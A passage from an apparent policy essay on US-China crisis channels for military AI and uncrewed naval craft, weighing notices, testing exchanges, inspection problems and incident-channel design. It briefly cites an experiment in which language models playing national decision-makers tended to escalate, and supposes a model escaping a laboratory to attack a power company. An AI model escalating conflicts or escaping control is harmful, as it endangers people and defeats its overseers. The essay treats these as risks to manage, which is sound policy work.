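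Deployment notices would work less well than launch notices. A radar crew can confirm a missile launch within minutes, but small craft are hard to find and count. If a navy announces ten vessels and sends thirty, its rival may never know. The notice would still help explain the vessels the rival does see.

Marks that show autonomy look even weaker. An observer cannot tell whether a mark is truthful, and a craft may switch between remote control and autonomy during a patrol. The 2021 CNAS paper warns that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be more dangerous than no signal. Marks would work better if they showed something observers can sometimes check, such as whether a craft carries weapons.

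Exchanges about testing could cover standards, procedures and the training of operators. They could also cover how to test language models in simulated crises. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five models played national decision-makers and all of them tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Those models are now badly out of date, but two militaries could compare methods for running such tests on commercial models without discussing the systems they have in service.

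Closed areas are easiest to agree on where they matter least, because the most dangerous waters are usually those that both sides claim, and keeping craft out of them can look like a concession. Shugart suggests areas where uncrewed craft would be unarmed, to be announced only when tension rises. A ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft would have required little sacrifice in 2021, when Horowitz and Scharre knew of no country that deployed them this way. But it would be hard to verify, and it could conflict with the American policy of not discussing whether particular ships carry nuclear weapons.

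Shugart wants Washington to start with a declaration alongside its allies, then negotiate small changes to its existing rules with China, and leave more ambitious measures for later. Either side could suspend everything except the nuclear commitments at any time. That would make the rules easier to accept, but would also let either side drop them just as a crisis began. Shugart concedes that the rules may be of limited use in a crisis, partly because governments might want to use uncrewed craft to put pressure on each other at lower risk.

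### Would safer AI make a rival stronger?

Imbrie and Kania's worry that safety cooperation could help a rival field better weapons sooner has become more concrete as AI has developed. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives examples. Developers can use human feedback to make a model safer or to make it follow party ideology. A test that measures how well a model carries out cyberattacks can also help train it to carry them out. Research into how models work has occasionally led to more efficient designs.

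The United States shared technology for locking nuclear weapons against unauthorised use with the Soviet Union, according to RAND. It withheld the technology from Pakistan, partly because officials feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, helping a rival test an AI system makes accidents less likely if the rival would deploy the system anyway, but it could increase the danger if doubts about the system are the only thing stopping the rival from deploying it.

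This objection is serious for sharing technical safety methods but weaker for discussing test procedures in general terms. It barely applies to a notice that a vessel will patrol an area, or to a call about a vessel that has gone off course. RAND itself suggests incident reporting and risk management as safer subjects than technical research.

### Could talks drift into limits?

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but advises Washington not to sign anything. It warns that dialogue can turn into limits that only one side honours, and gives two examples. After Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934, the other signatories still had fleets designed around the old limits. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons in 1972, then secretly built a huge programme to make them.

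Both examples concern limits on weapons. A country can answer an incident line or announce a patrol without giving up any ships or models, and R Street accepts hotlines and crisis channels for this reason. The objection does apply to closed areas and to a ban on nuclear-armed drones. It may also apply to a rule that autonomous craft never shoot first, since a navy that followed the rule would be at a disadvantage against one that did not.

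But the advice not to sign anything goes too far. Officers could use the naval agreement of 1972 and the launch agreement of 1988 for decades partly because both were written down. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026 appears in no published text, so officers have nothing comparable to consult. Governments can reduce the risk of drift by stating in the text that a channel creates no limits on AI.

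### Can anyone inspect software safely?

Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspectors would need access to an AI system's inner workings to tell whether it was military, and that this access could expose other weapons and commercial products that rely on similar software. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this problem to a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs and let each other monitor them.

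Large data centres are visible and use a great deal of power, so such monitoring is more practical than the usual description of AI as invisible software suggests. But the records could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computing is. Governments that feared this would release less data, and their rivals, still uncertain, would demand more access, which would increase the fear of spying. Better AI analysis could make this worse by extracting more secrets from the same records. Daley proposes designing the monitoring so that the inspected side can check exactly what the other side learns, but he does not claim that this would work against a determined state.

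This is a strong objection to limits on AI. Daley notes that exchanging warnings requires less of both sides than a cap on capabilities, because they can keep developing AI. But a government that expects a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that rivals manage behaviour instead of capabilities, though they accept that rivals could then respond only after a violation has done its damage.

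Channels avoid most, but not all, of the inspection problem. A navy can report where its vessel went without revealing any code. If the rival asks why the vessel turned, an honest answer may expose a weakness that the rival could exploit in a war. Channels for AI should therefore require each side to say what happened and what it is doing about it, but let each side decide whether to disclose the technical cause.

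### What the September channel would need

The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to create an incident channel but have not published its rules. The channel would first need a definition of an incident to be useful to the two militaries. One possible definition is any event in which an AI system does something its operators did not intend and that the other government might mistake for a deliberate act. This would cover a drone that strays into foreign airspace and a model that escapes from a laboratory and attacks a power company. It would leave out a faulty recommendation that a staff officer rejects before any forces move.

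The definition depends on intention, not malfunction, because an autonomous system can follow its program exactly and still do something its commander would never have ordered. It also doesn't require anyone to know the cause before sending a message. The first message could state whose system it is, whether anyone ordered the action, whether anyone now controls the system, and where it is or what it is attacking. The U.S. Navy's 2008 instruction similarly tells commanders not to delay their first report while they gather evidence.

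Each side would also need to name an office that is open at all hours. The State Department's nuclear risk centre already has staff who routinely handle urgent notices. China's choice is harder because its foreign and commerce ministries cannot give orders to the PLA. A civilian office could run the line if a military duty officer had to respond within a fixed time.

Unlike the economic officials who negotiated the channel, that officer would have to be able to find the craft and order it home, or at least reach someone who can. This may be the hardest requirement to meet, since the PLA has twice kept AI off the agenda of military talks. Limiting the PLA's role at first to confirming facts about particular incidents would require less of it than a general discussion of military AI.

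Even a well-staffed line between capitals would be too slow for some encounters. If the destroyer in the earlier example were Chinese, news of the fault would have to travel from the American operator to Washington, then to Beijing and out to the ship within nine minutes. The faulty vessel's own broadcast would have to prevent the first shot. The line would be more useful in the following hours, when leaders in Beijing were deciding whether they had been attacked.

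Regular drills would show how long all this takes. The two offices could exchange a test message every day and work through an invented incident a few times a year, including one with a forged voice or a false report. They could also practise deciding what to report. In 2022, half a century after the naval agreement, the U.S. Navy was still complaining that its crews reported too few incidents with Russia. For craft with no crew, a navy would have to assign someone ashore to report incidents or have the craft flag close encounters automatically. The two governments would also need to agree that drills continue during political disputes, unlike the military talks that China suspended in August 2022.
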